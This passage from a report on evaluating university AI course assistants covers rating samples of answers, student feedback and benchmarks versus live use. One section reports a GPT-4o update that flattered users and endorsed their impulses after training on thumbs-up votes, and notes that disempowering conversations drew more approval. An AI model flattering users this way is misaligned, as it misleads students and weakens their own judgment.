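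0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 1.6% + 4% = 5.6%

Readers of the report can't detect the mistake from the 11 percent alone, so the staff should publish each group's size and number of ratings next to the result.

With weighting, all the designs below give 5.6 percent on average, but they differ in how far the estimate from a single sample is likely to be from the truth. The last column gives the standard error, a measure of this typical distance, for 200 ratings in each design.

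| Design | Routine answers rated | Flagged answers rated | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 160 | about 40 | 1.5 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 160 | 40 | 1.4 points |
| Flagged answers oversampled | 100 | 100 | 1.2 points |
| Nearly all flagged answers | 20 | 180 | 2.5 points |

Moderate oversampling helps here because the flagged answers vary more, and extra ratings make the estimate for them more precise. Rating 180 of the 200 flagged answers is worse than using no strata, because it leaves only 20 ratings for the routine answers. Each of those 20 stands for 40 answers in the log, so one error more or less moves the overall estimate by 4 points.

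The benefit also depends on how well the flag predicts errors. If flagged and routine answers were both wrong 5.6 percent of the time, the equal split would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such designs in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data for which people had already rated every item, so they could compare each estimate with the full result. They grouped items into strata by automated judges' scores. In eight comparisons of human preferences, the average squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher without these strata. Oversampling was much less reliable. When the team shifted ratings towards strata where the automatic scores implied more uncertainty, the squared error fell for 13 of 19 question-answering systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from a 50 percent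 fall to a 72 percent rise.

In one of the bad cases, the scores for the top stratum were close to certainty, so the rule cut the number of ratings there from 25 to 5. But human raters had found that only 77 percent of the answers in that stratum had support in their cited source. A flag based on a model's confidence misses answers that are confidently wrong, which are the ones staff most need to catch. Liu and colleagues advise starting with proportional sampling.

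They also warn against using too many strata. With 100 ratings spread over 40 strata, 30 of the strata got only two ratings each. Fewer, larger strata worked better.

Oversampling helps most when staff are looking for something rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation of measuring how well a model found texts on uncommon topics. The researchers took 60 texts from each of ten strata and weighted the results. Their estimate of the share of relevant texts that the model found had almost three times less variance than under random sampling. A university might use the same approach for questions about disability accommodations, which few students ask but where a wrong answer does serious harm. Frequency weighting gives such questions almost no influence on the overall rate, so staff should report them separately.

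### What complaints leave out

Reviewing only the answers that students complain about doesn't show how often the assistant is wrong. The number of justified complaints equals the number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong answers that students notice and report. If 1,000 answers lead to 8 justified complaints, the assistant may have made 56 errors, of which students reported one in seven, or 16, of which they reported half. Dividing justified complaints by all complaints doesn't give the error rate either, since it only shows how often complaining students are right.

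The unreported errors are also likely to be worse. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), on a model's feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. A student who wrote 0.30€ and is told that the right answer is 30 cents will notice the error. But a student who reads a fluent explanation of correlation that leaves out ordinal data has no reason to complain and is left with an incomplete understanding of the topic.

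To find errors of this kind, someone who knows the subject has to read answers that nobody complained about. Complaints are still useful, because staff can treat the answers that drew them as a separate stratum and rate every one, provided they also sample the rest.

### Who is missing from the log

Raters can only read the conversations that students agree to share. In the StudyChat course, 203 of the 295 students agreed to take part in the research. The other 92 had the same access to the chatbot, but the researchers did not collect their data, so nobody can rate the answers they received.

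This biases the result only if students who decline differ in what they ask or how they ask it. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. University of Michigan researchers emailed 4,000 students a hypothetical question about sharing their learning data, and 272 responded (*Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data*, University of Michigan School of Information, 2021). Women responded more often than men, and white students far more often than Black students. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who agreed to donate their ChatGPT history for a follow-up and people who did not both sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. However, they were all established users whose histories the researchers could already see, so the comparison leaves out everyone who had refused from the start.

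How staff ask also affects who is in the sample. In *FATE in MMLA* (2024), which interviewed students about data collection in a classroom simulation, one student said they probably would not have taken part if they had needed to opt in. Others preferred opting in because it gave them control and avoided misunderstandings. Asking students to export and hand over their own chats loses even more people. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80 percent were willing to donate data but only a third of these did so, or 27 percent overall.

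*Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) describes an opt-out procedure for adult postgraduates, in which a student's data are deleted if the student withdraws. This is fair to the student, but a sample can shrink after the raters have finished, so staff should record how many exchanges it contained when they computed the result.

Weighting can correct some of the bias from using only consenting students' queries. If first-year students send half of all queries but only a third of those from consenting students, the answers they receive can be given more weight. This works if the first-years who consented resemble those who didn't. Weighting can't account for students who never open the assistant, like 85 percent of those in the Maryland trial. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) points out that logs reflect only active and frequent users. An error rate from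 the log applies to the answers already given, and it may not hold once non-users start asking questions.

Removing personal data can distort the sample further, because the usual tools damage the questions. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 tutoring sessions that a platform had cleaned with Microsoft Presidio, a standard program for removing personal data. The program had removed text from 4,648 messages, and 65 percent of these had lost text that wasn't personal. In one message about converting radians to degrees, the student had apparently typed 180/pi, and the program replaced the 180 with a label for a course number, so a rater can't tell whether the student had the conversion right. The program also missed 159 names. It tends to overlook names in lowercase greetings such as "hey olivia".

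More than half of the mistaken deletions were in the passages with the most mathematics, which made up 37 percent of the material. If staff discard damaged messages, they will therefore lose more of the mathematical questions than of the small talk. In a programming course, by contrast, McNichols and colleagues found personal data mostly in pasted error messages, which contain folder and account names. Their script removed 6,413 possible cases.

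*Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a better method. It first marks everything that could be personal, then has a language model read the surrounding dialogue to decide, for instance, whether "Riemann" is a student or part of "Riemann sums". On 200 tutoring transcripts, the best version caught about 98 percent of the personal data, and 93 to 95 percent of what it removed was personal, compared with 15 to 30 percent for Presidio. The whole process can run on the university's own machines, so no transcript has to leave them. Where the rules let course staff read the unredacted log, it is simplest for them to rate the original text and redact only what they publish.

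### Cost, delay and harm

Rating takes a lot of expert time. For *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming classes, two instructors each rated two pieces of feedback on each of 274 randomly chosen student questions, a total of 1,096 ratings. At five minutes per answer, even 200 ratings by one person take about 17 hours.

The number of ratings needed hardly grows with the number of students. In our example, rating 200 of 1,000 queries gave a standard error of 1.5 points under simple random sampling. With 100,000 queries and the same error rate, 200 ratings would give a standard error of 1.6 points. A large university therefore needs only slightly more ratings than a small course for one overall figure, but it needs another set of ratings for each course or kind of question it wants to report separately.

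Live answers do have to be rated again for every new version of the assistant, because earlier ratings apply only to the version that produced those answers. This makes rating live answers a poor way to choose among ten prompts.

Delay is easier to reduce. Staff who rate a fixed fraction of each week's queries can fix a faulty document in week three instead of waiting until the end of the semester. But if 60 percent of the queries come in exam week, 60 percent of the rating work does too, and teachers are already busy with the exam. The ratings may then arrive too late for the students who needed the corrections.

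Those students have also already read the wrong answers, which is Van Mullem and colleagues' main objection. Rating can only limit the damage. With 100 ratings from each group, the raters in our example find 22 of the 56 errors, and the other 34 students are never told about theirs. Staff can send the 22 students a correction only if they can trace the answers back to them. Liu and colleagues in Colorado anonymized all their data, which protects students' privacy but makes it impossible to write to a student who received a wrong formula. One compromise is to give the raters coded identities and let one other person hold the key. Testing before release avoids some of this harm, but not all of it.

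### What the student needed

A rater can check a formula without knowing anything about the student, but to judge whether the answer helped, the rater has to guess what the student knew and wanted. In the EPFL calculus study, instructors had to infer the intent of each question from its text, and they agreed much less about relevance than about correctness. *ClassAid* notes that instructors also differ on whether a student would benefit more from a hint or from technical guidance, because such decisions have no single correct answer. A written rubric can make raters more consistent, but they would still have to guess what the student knew and wanted.

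The student's next message gives some evidence of whether an answer helped. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) classifies what students do in the turn after each answer, and the reanalysis of the StudyChat log treats it as a sign of confusion if the student repeats the question, rephrases the same difficulty or makes the same error again. If a student writes back "but where does the 1/2 come from", the answer was incomplete for that student, even though it may look complete to an expert. Raters should judge correctness before they see the reply, so that a student's thanks doesn't lead them to rate a wrong formula more favorably.

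Often the student sends no next message. In the Colorado conversations that ended after one answer, the student may have been satisfied or may have given up and asked a friend, and the log would be the same either way.

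## The case for asking students, and how well students judge answers

When a student reads one answer and leaves, the simplest way to find out whether it helped is to ask the student. Students know what they meant by the question and whether the answer got them unstuck, which raters have to guess. A feedback button under every answer also costs almost nothing to run, and it can collect ratings during exam week, when teachers have no time to rate answers.

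The log doesn't contain everything students know. Before the semester at KAIST, Kweon and colleagues asked students whether they had ever held back a question from a human instructor because it might be a burden or sound silly, and 58 percent said they had. After the semester, students rated their comfort with the assistant on a scale from −1 (less comfortable than with a human) to 1 (more comfortable). Those who had held back questions averaged 0.76, and the others averaged 0.47.

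Complaints can also help models fix answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. They had a model rewrite each answer twice, once with the objection and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 89 percent of cases with the objection and 70 percent without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53 percent of cases with the objection and 26 percent without it.

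This comparison somewhat favors the objection, because a rewrite succeeded if it dealt with the objection and only one of the two versions came from a model that had seen it. The automated judge's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In a second, cleaner test, the team planted errors in good answers, so they knew what a repair had to restore. For example, they deleted the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts. Simulated complaints raised Gemini's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and Qwen's from 43 to 78 percent, and on this test the judge agreed well with the human check, with a kappa of 0.81.

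*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) is more skeptical and describes such feedback as noisy when developers use it to train models. Praise was less useful than complaints because it tended to follow poor prompts. In one example, the user was pleased that the model had broken its safety rules. In data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, only about 48 percent of complaints pointed to something that would matter to everyone with the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is adding a requirement, and the recipe may otherwise be fine. Course staff should probably still keep complaints about personal preferences, because a rater can't see that a student only wanted a hint.

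### Buttons and stars

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a student liked an answer at that moment, but not why. Few students press either button. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, put both buttons under automated comments on essays in a university English course with 1,899 participating students. GPT-4o found the errors, and in two of the three versions it also wrote the comments. Students viewed 19,470 comments and voted on about 3 percent of them. Only 259 students ever voted, and half of the class never opened the comments.

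Likes made up 92 percent of the votes. To check the votes, the team had four experienced English teachers rate a sample of the comments. Comments with a like averaged 4.12, those with a dislike 3.83, and those viewed without a vote 4.04. The differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. However, the whole course produced only 45 dislikes, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship. Students explained 22 of their dislikes, and 20 of those explanations said that the comment was wrong. Dislikes are therefore worth reading, but they are far too rare to give an error rate.

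Star ratings record degrees of approval, but students tend to use only the top of the scale. In *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025), students rated individual answers from a course assistant on a five-star scale, and the averages for four kinds of question ranged from 4.57 to 4.77. For general course information, 81 percent of the ratings were fives and the average was 4.64, so even a perfect assistant could have raised it by only 0.36. The one- and two-star ratings, about 5 percent of the total, are easier to act on because staff can read the answers that received them.

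### What silence does to the average

The share of thumbs-up among the votes depends on who votes as much as on how good the answers are. Let *q* be the share of good answers, *a* the share of good answers that get a thumbs-up, and *b* the share of bad answers that get a thumbs-down. If students never misjudge an answer, then

share of thumbs-up = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Suppose 90 percent of an assistant's answers are good. If students upvote 1 percent of the good answers and downvote 20 percent of the bad ones, 31 percent of the votes are upvotes. If they instead upvote 5 percent of the good answers and downvote 2 percent of the bad ones, 96 percent of the votes are upvotes.

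In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) expect the first pattern, in which annoyed users are more likely to vote. The two Cisco engineers cite their own earlier filing on a deployed system with 34 percent positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83 percent. The many likes in the English course would fit the second pattern, or simply a good system. Staff can't assume they know the direction of the bias.

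If students vote more often on some topics than on others, weighting each topic's share of thumbs-up by the topic's share of the log corrects for this. It doesn't help if bad answers attract more votes than good ones within a topic.

The votes alone can't fix that second problem, because there are two vote counts and three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 answers on one topic drew 9 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. An assistant with 90 percent good answers would get these votes if *a* were 1 percent and *b* 20 percent, but so would one with 50 percent good answers if *a* were 1.8 percent and *b* 4 percent.

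In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, methods without outside information on response rates missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. A rough assumption about how often each kind of vote arrives cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. The study simulated the voters and used GPT-4's scores as the true quality, so nobody knows how well this works with students. A university can estimate *q* more directly, without using votes, by having teachers rate a random sample of the answers.

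Staff can also ask students about randomly chosen answers, instead of leaving students to decide when to give feedback. *A Large-Scale Observational Study on Obtaining Lightweight, Randomized Weekly Student Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for whole courses, which asks a random part of the class for feedback each week. Across 103 course offerings, mostly in computer science, the response rate was 39.8 percent. That is much higher than 3 percent, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of views.

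When staff ask for feedback on randomly chosen answers, some students still won't respond, but staff can measure how many don't. Suppose staff ask about 500 random answers, and students respond about 200 of them, saying that 20 did not help. The share of unhelpful answers is 10 percent among those with responses. Among all 500, it could be anywhere from 4 percent, if every answer without a response helped, to 64 percent, if none did. If staff then follow up with a random 30 of the 300 students who didn't respond, and six say the answer did not help, the combined estimate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16 percent.

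### Surveys and interviews

A survey records what students think of the assistant as a whole, and it can include students who rarely used it. In the KAIST course, Kweon and colleagues required students to answer three surveys to complete the course and assured them that their replies would not affect their grades. Of the 477 students, 472 agreed to let the team analyze their data, so non-response was hardly a problem.

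On a five-point scale, average helpfulness fell slightly, from 3.64 in the first round to 3.60 in the second and 3.54 in the third. The change differed with how often students used the assistant. Helpfulness rose by about 0.2 points among the 128 students who asked five questions or more, but fell from 3.72 to 3.26 among the 107 who tried the assistant fewer than five times.

In the first round, students rated how helpful they expected the assistant to be, before anyone had used it. The fall in light users' ratings therefore reflects disappointment and doesn't show that the answers got worse. Kweon and colleagues suggest that longer use helps students recognize the assistant's value. But students may also use the assistant less because they find it unhelpful, since a student whose first two answers are poor has little reason to ask a third question. If the first explanation is right, staff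 should encourage light users to keep going. If the second is right, they should read the first few answers those students received. Staff can't determine which is right from the averages, but they could from the log.

Students' trust rose from 3.27 to 3.51, still well below the 4.38 they gave human instructors. Whether this rise is good depends on how well students can tell right answers from wrong ones.

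Most surveys are voluntary and reach a smaller part of the class. For *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026), 31 of 63 students responded, one of whom had not used the tool, and the paper notes possible self-selection. Those who didn't respond might include both students who gave up on the tool and students who were content with it. Incentives help, and in *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, students earned 1 percent of their course grade for completing the exit survey. When a survey carries credit, though, it's wise to hide students' names from the teachers who grade the course.

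Interviews reach the fewest students, usually volunteers with time and something to say, so they can't be used to estimate rates. But they are the best way to learn why students did what they did, such as why they believed a wrong answer.

### Reading the rating next to the conversation

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tried collecting a rating, a comment and the full conversation together in *MonitrLLM*. For two weeks, 26 students at a university in the northeastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would. When a conversation seemed worth reflecting on, they used a browser extension to write what they had wanted and how it had gone, rate the conversation from 1 to 5 and attach a link to it. This produced 194 reports with readable transcripts.

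The average rating was 4.19, and 80 percent of the conversations got a 4 or 5. Two researchers then read each student's notes and the transcript, and counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own note or rating showed that the goal had not been met. By this standard, 45 conversations (23 percent) failed. Only 12 conversations were rated 1 or 2, so someone who checked only those would have missed at least 33 of the failures.

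In one conversation, a student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 and called the answers helpful, but added that they were wrong about 10 percent of the time. The transcript and the rating both suggested a productive session, so the errors were apparent only from the student's comment.

The transcripts showed, as the ratings could not, that conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for those that ended after one answer. In the longer conversations, which developers often count as a sign of engagement, the student was frequently trying to clarify the task for the model.

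The ratings also varied with the kind of failure:

| What went wrong | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts led nowhere | 10 | 2.60 |
| The model misread the question | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied, for no clear reason | 11 | 3.18 |
| The model got facts wrong | 7 | 3.57 |
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |

(The other two failures were a task the model couldn't do and a request for sources that it met badly. Both got a 4.)

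Students marked the model down more for misreading them than for telling them something false. Ojewale and colleagues think this is because some students only partly noticed the factual errors. The researchers treat the seven cases as a lower bound. An error the student missed completely would count as a success in this study.

The 23 percent applies only to conversations that students chose to report. The team suggests also collecting a random sample of conversations, with the students' consent, to see how much the rate in that sample differs.

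### Whether students notice wrong answers

Students rarely report wrong answers. Among the KAIST students who had asked at least five questions, 10 reported incorrect answers, 22 complained about speed, and 69 reported no problems. In *WIP* (2025), a study of a GPT-4o tutor for circuit analysis, about 91 percent of 66 student responses described the tutor's homework feedback as helpful, and one reported errors. Another student wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct, and the developers categorized this comment as "Other".

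These numbers could mean that wrong answers were rare or that students did not recognize them. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, which is easiest if they plant the errors themselves.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) programmed a chatbot for introductory statistics to make particular factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could consult an online textbook and search engines at any time. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the team told participants to use a button under each answer to report any problem, and paid a small bonus for reports.

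On average, a learner had about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error and not bothered to report it, but the gap in accuracy suggests that many believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that they probably don't explain most of it.

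At a 15 percent reporting rate, 100 wrong answers lead to 15 reports, and these learners had instructions, a button for reporting and a bonus. Students working to a deadline have at most the button, so they would probably report fewer.

The surveys and interviews in the study help to explain the low rate. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows little about the topic or is mistaken about it. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially on topics that were new to them. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

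Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. This makes it risky to compare courses by their number of complaints, because a course with many international students may receive fewer even if its assistant makes more mistakes. The errors also reduced learners' accuracy more among women and among those with less prior knowledge of statistics.

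Students' judgment looks somewhat better in other experiments. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to one of four conditions on twelve math problems: correct feedback, feedback that was wrong half of the time, feedback that was always wrong, or no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be, and those with more prior knowledge were better at spotting the errors. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved significantly, perhaps because they noticed the errors and spent longer on the problems. Students can evidently tell a tutor that is always wrong from one that is always right. Judging a course assistant that errs in a few percent of its answers is harder, because its many correct answers give students good reason to trust the next one.

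*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT during quizzes, and concluded that they did not rely on it too much. When its advice was both incorrect and irrelevant, students followed it and answered incorrectly in 13 conversations, and rejected it and answered correctly in 9. They rejected bad advice more often than students in the statistics experiment, who did so 15 percent of the time, but the counts are very small and irrelevant advice is easier to reject.

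How many errors students catch also depends on how the assistant writes. In a follow-up experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that learners caught more logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. So if students complain more after staff shorten the answers, they may be reading more critically rather than getting worse answers.

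### Satisfaction and learning

Even a student who detects every factual error may be a poor judge of teaching. Kobler and colleagues argue that people mistake ease for understanding, so a smooth answer that removes all the effort feels like learning. They examined ten recent language-technology papers that had tested educational systems with real students, and nine of them relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned.

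They checked the argument on 100 conversations from RECIPE4U, a collection of dialogues between ChatGPT and students in Korean university writing courses. The students had rated each response from 1 to 5, and the team compared each conversation's average rating with four measures of the student's behavior. None of the correlations with satisfaction differed reliably from zero: −0.02 for exploring the subject rather than extracting answers, 0.08 for engagement, −0.11 for resisting hints and −0.03 for signs of copied assignments.

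Kobler and colleagues read this as a disconnect between satisfaction and good teaching. The result is narrower, because all four measures describe what students did, not whether ChatGPT's answers were correct or well explained. GPT-4.1-mini scored three of the four measures, and its scoring errors would weaken any real correlation. Still, students were about equally satisfied whether they explored or just collected answers, so staff can't use satisfaction to tell which they did.

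Choosing an assistant by its ratings can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which probably made the problem worse, although several other changes contributed. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI gave their response more weight.

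*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern among general users of an AI system. Conversations that the researchers flagged as potentially disempowering, because they could weaken people's own judgment or control, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. The equivalent in a programming course is giving a student the complete solution. If staff keep whichever prompt earns more thumbs-up, they may gradually end up with an assistant that does students' homework for them.

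### What to ask instead

Defenders of student feedback argue, with good reason, that these studies test students on the wrong questions. Students can tell when an answer is slow, unclear, incomplete or off-topic, even though they are unreliable judges of whether a formula is right.

The KAIST survey supports the case for asking students. Students found the assistant slow. The developers found that it took no longer than ChatGPT to produce an answer, but it displayed the whole text at once, while ChatGPT shows words as it generates them. The fix is to change the display. Students also reported equations that appeared as raw code, which the developers had not seen in their own testing, and answers that kept too closely to the course materials. In the database course, students asked for guidance on specific parts of their designs and for less repetition.

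Even here, students' feedback has limits. In the 900 real conversations with teachers' chatbots in *EduWild*, breaches of the teacher's workflow and boundaries were more common than incorrect content. Students can report being overloaded when a chatbot asks four things at once, but they often can't report that it broke a rule, because they don't know the rule. If the chatbot was supposed to withhold the solution, they may be glad that it gave it to them.

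How much students' answers can tell us depends largely on how the question is worded. *Can Automated Feedback Turn Students into Happy Prologians?* (2025), on a feedback tool for the programming language Prolog, reports that 74 percent of students agreed that the tool had helped to increase their grade. Students can't know this, because they never saw the grade they would have got without the tool. The table lists suggested replacements for this and other common questions.

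| Common question | Question a student can answer | What staff can do with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Was the answer correct? | Did you check it against anything, and did the two agree? | Send disagreements to a teacher |
| Was the assistant helpful? | Did it answer the question you meant to ask? | Check the search query and the retrieved passages |
| How satisfied are you? | What was missing or unclear? | Add a document or change the prompt |
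| Did it improve your grade? | What did you do next? | Compare the reply with the student's next attempt |

It is enough to show students one of these questions at a time, below a random selection of the assistant's answers. Staff should store each student's reply with the conversation it refers to, because "It didn't answer my question" is hard to act on without the question, and the student will have forgotten the question by the end of the semester.

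## Do test scores predict the quality of live answers?

Staff want a test score to predict two things. The first is how often an assistant will answer students correctly. If it gets 85 percent of the test questions right, will about 85 percent of its answers to students also be right? The second is whether the version that does best on the test will also do best in use. A test can predict one well and the other poorly. If every version scores twenty points lower with students than on the test, staff will still choose the best one, but they will overestimate how often its answers are correct.

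Three studies of university assistants compare test results with something closer to real use. In Warsaw, researchers ran the same searches on generated questions and student questions. A team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) built a benchmark (a published test set) and then ran an assistant in a course for two years. At EPFL, instructors rated answers to past student questions before the assistant went live on the course forum. None of the three studies rated test answers and live answers by the same standard, so their results need careful interpretation.

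### Generated questions in Warsaw

Many developers have a language model write their test questions from the assistant's documents, because this is fast and nearly free. To see how well such questions represent real ones, Kucia and Gawlik gave MiNIonek's documents to Google's Gemini Notebook, which produced 1,851 questions with its default settings. They compared these with the 322 questions from their survey of 89 students.

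The generated questions differed from the students' questions in length and topic. They averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One generated question asks, in a full sentence, which administrative requirements students have to fulfill before they can register for another semester. The students themselves wrote things like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". Class schedules made up 27 percent of the students' questions but 8 percent of the generated ones, and questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the generated set. The academic calendar was the subject of 7.5 percent of the students' questions but was not a topic in the generated set.

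The researchers could run the search test only on the 165 student questions that annotators had matched to a page containing the answer. They counted how often this page was among the top five results. Two of the three search setups used embeddings alone, in different databases. The third added a keyword search, which ranks pages by the exact words they share with the question.

| Search setup | Right page in top five, generated questions | Right page in top five, students' questions | Time per query |
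|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Qdrant, embeddings | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Qdrant, embeddings and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

Keyword search helps when a long question repeats many of the page's words, but a query like "Timetable?" contains almost nothing to match. If staff had chosen a setup based on the generated questions, they would have picked the third setup, and students would have waited eight times as long as with the fastest one without getting better results.

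Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts on students' questions, where the third setup falls behind the second. The third setup did lose its clear lead, but calling this an inversion is a little strong. The second setup had 90 hits on 165 questions (54.5 percent) and the third had 87 (52.7 percent), and a difference of three could easily be chance.

The drop of 29 to 37 points is too large to be chance, even with the smaller number of student questions. In 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the third setup never scored below 82 percent. The mix of topics explains only part of the drop, since scores fell in six of the seven largest topics the two sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where students' short questions easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were too elaborate.

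Even the search's 54.5 percent is no better than what a program would have scored by ignoring the question and always returning the five most requested pages. The academic calendar alone held the answer to a quarter of the 165 questions. On the generated questions, the same program would have scored only 23.3 percent. The real search may still be far more useful, because it can find rarely requested pages that the simple program always misses, but we can't tell from the score. Staff who test a search on students' questions should also compute this baseline.

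The study shows that generated questions made the search in this collection look much better than students' questions did, and favored a setup that had no advantage for students. It doesn't show that expert-written questions would mislead staff similarly, because no expert wrote any of the 1,851 questions. Someone who has worked at the faculty's front desk would surely have asked about the calendar, though perhaps still in full sentences.

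The students' questions are also only a substitute for live queries, because they came from a survey. Kucia and Gawlik suspect that people type less in a survey than they would to an assistant whose answer they need. Longer live queries might make the right page easier to find. The annotators also matched each question to one page, so a second page giving the same date would presumably have counted as a miss. Finally, the study measured the search, not the answers. An assistant that replies to "Timetable?" by asking for the student's year and program may do well even after a search that scored as a failure.

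### Missing material at UBC

*Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes a benchmark built from seven open textbooks on subjects from business law to microbiology. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked them once. Some questions concern a single concept, while others require a calculation, combine several sections or contain a false premise. Every question comes from a textbook in the collection, so the passage needed to answer it always exists, and the assistant can fail only by not finding that passage or not using it.

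Under these conditions, better search looked like the way to improve the assistant. When GPT-4o-mini used passages found by the assistant's own search, its answers had an average similarity of 0.854 to the reference answers, measured by comparing embeddings. When the team gave it the right passages directly, the similarity rose to 0.886.

The team then ran an assistant in a computer science course at UBC, and teaching assistants assessed its answers to students. The assistant used GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o-mini in 2024.

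| Teaching assistants' assessment | 2023 (75 queries) | 2024 (451 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers, leaving out invalid questions | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Questions that needed material the assistant lacked | 72.2% | 86.3% |
| Harmful or wrong answers | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Invalid questions, which were not answerable | 21.5% | 13.5% |

(The categories overlap. The percentages for 2023 fit 79 queries, not the 75 that the paper reports.)

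Most live questions needed material that was not in the collection. Students wanted help with debugging and with the course's systems as well as facts from the documents. No search can find a missing document, and a test whose questions all come from the collection can't reveal what the collection lacks. This would be true even if the benchmark had used the course's own files. Wang and colleagues conclude that for a small collection the main problem is what the documents contain, and that missing material often led to plausible but potentially misleading answers.

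Their figures also show that answers were often helpful even when material was missing. In 2024, 389 of the 451 questions needed more material, yet the teaching assistants judged about 261 answers helpful. Even if the answers to the other 62 questions were all helpful, about 199 of the helpful answers must have been to questions with missing material. The model presumably answered many of these from general knowledge, which can be enough to explain a common error message but not to give the date of the midterm.

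The study can't show whether benchmark scores predict the quality of live answers, because it measured the two differently. The benchmark used textbooks on other subjects and an automated judge, which gave the GPT-4o-mini assistant 0.556 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Teaching assistants judged the live answers by whether they resolved the student's question. The 0.556 therefore can't be compared with the live figure of 66.9 percent.

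It is also hard to say why the results improved from 2023 to 2024. The team changed the model, the interface and the prompt, and added a store of earlier answers that handled 21 percent of the questions. Part of the improvement may also be chance, because there were so few queries in 2023.

### Test, forum and survey at EPFL

The EPFL study comes closest to a fair comparison, because its test questions came from earlier students of the same course. Students had posted more than 3,000 questions on the Calculus I forum over two semesters, and Barghorn and colleagues kept 2,738 of them with their answers. They fine-tuned a small open model from DeepSeek on most of these so that it would answer in the style of the course. The course instructor, who has taught for more than 20 years, picked 150 others by hand as a representative test set.

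Five calculus instructors rated the model's answers to the 150 questions. They found 75.3 percent fully correct and another 12 percent mostly correct. But only 44.7 percent fully matched what the student had wanted, and only 36 percent were as good as the instructor's original answer or better. The model did well when students wanted an explanation but poorly when they wanted a hint or a quick check of a result, because it tended to explain at length whatever the question.

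In fall 2025 the model began answering questions on the forum. Its answers appeared almost immediately, and the instructor reviewed them within 24 hours. By November 25, 154 students had asked 569 questions. The instructor endorsed 26.3 percent of the answers without changes, edited 1.4 percent, added a comment to 27.6 percent and deleted 44.7 percent.

The drop from 75 percent to 26 percent may overstate the decline in quality. In interviews, the instructor said that deleted answers were more often technically correct than factually wrong. These correct answers were deleted because they were too complex or addressed a different question from the one the student meant.

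A rough calculation supports this. On the test, 12.7 percent of the answers were incorrect. At that rate, about 72 of the forum answers would have been incorrect, but the instructor deleted about 254. Unless errors were more than three times as common on the forum, many of the deletions must have been for poor fit. The study doesn't report how many deletions had each cause, and nobody rated the live answers for correctness, so we don't know whether correctness fell.

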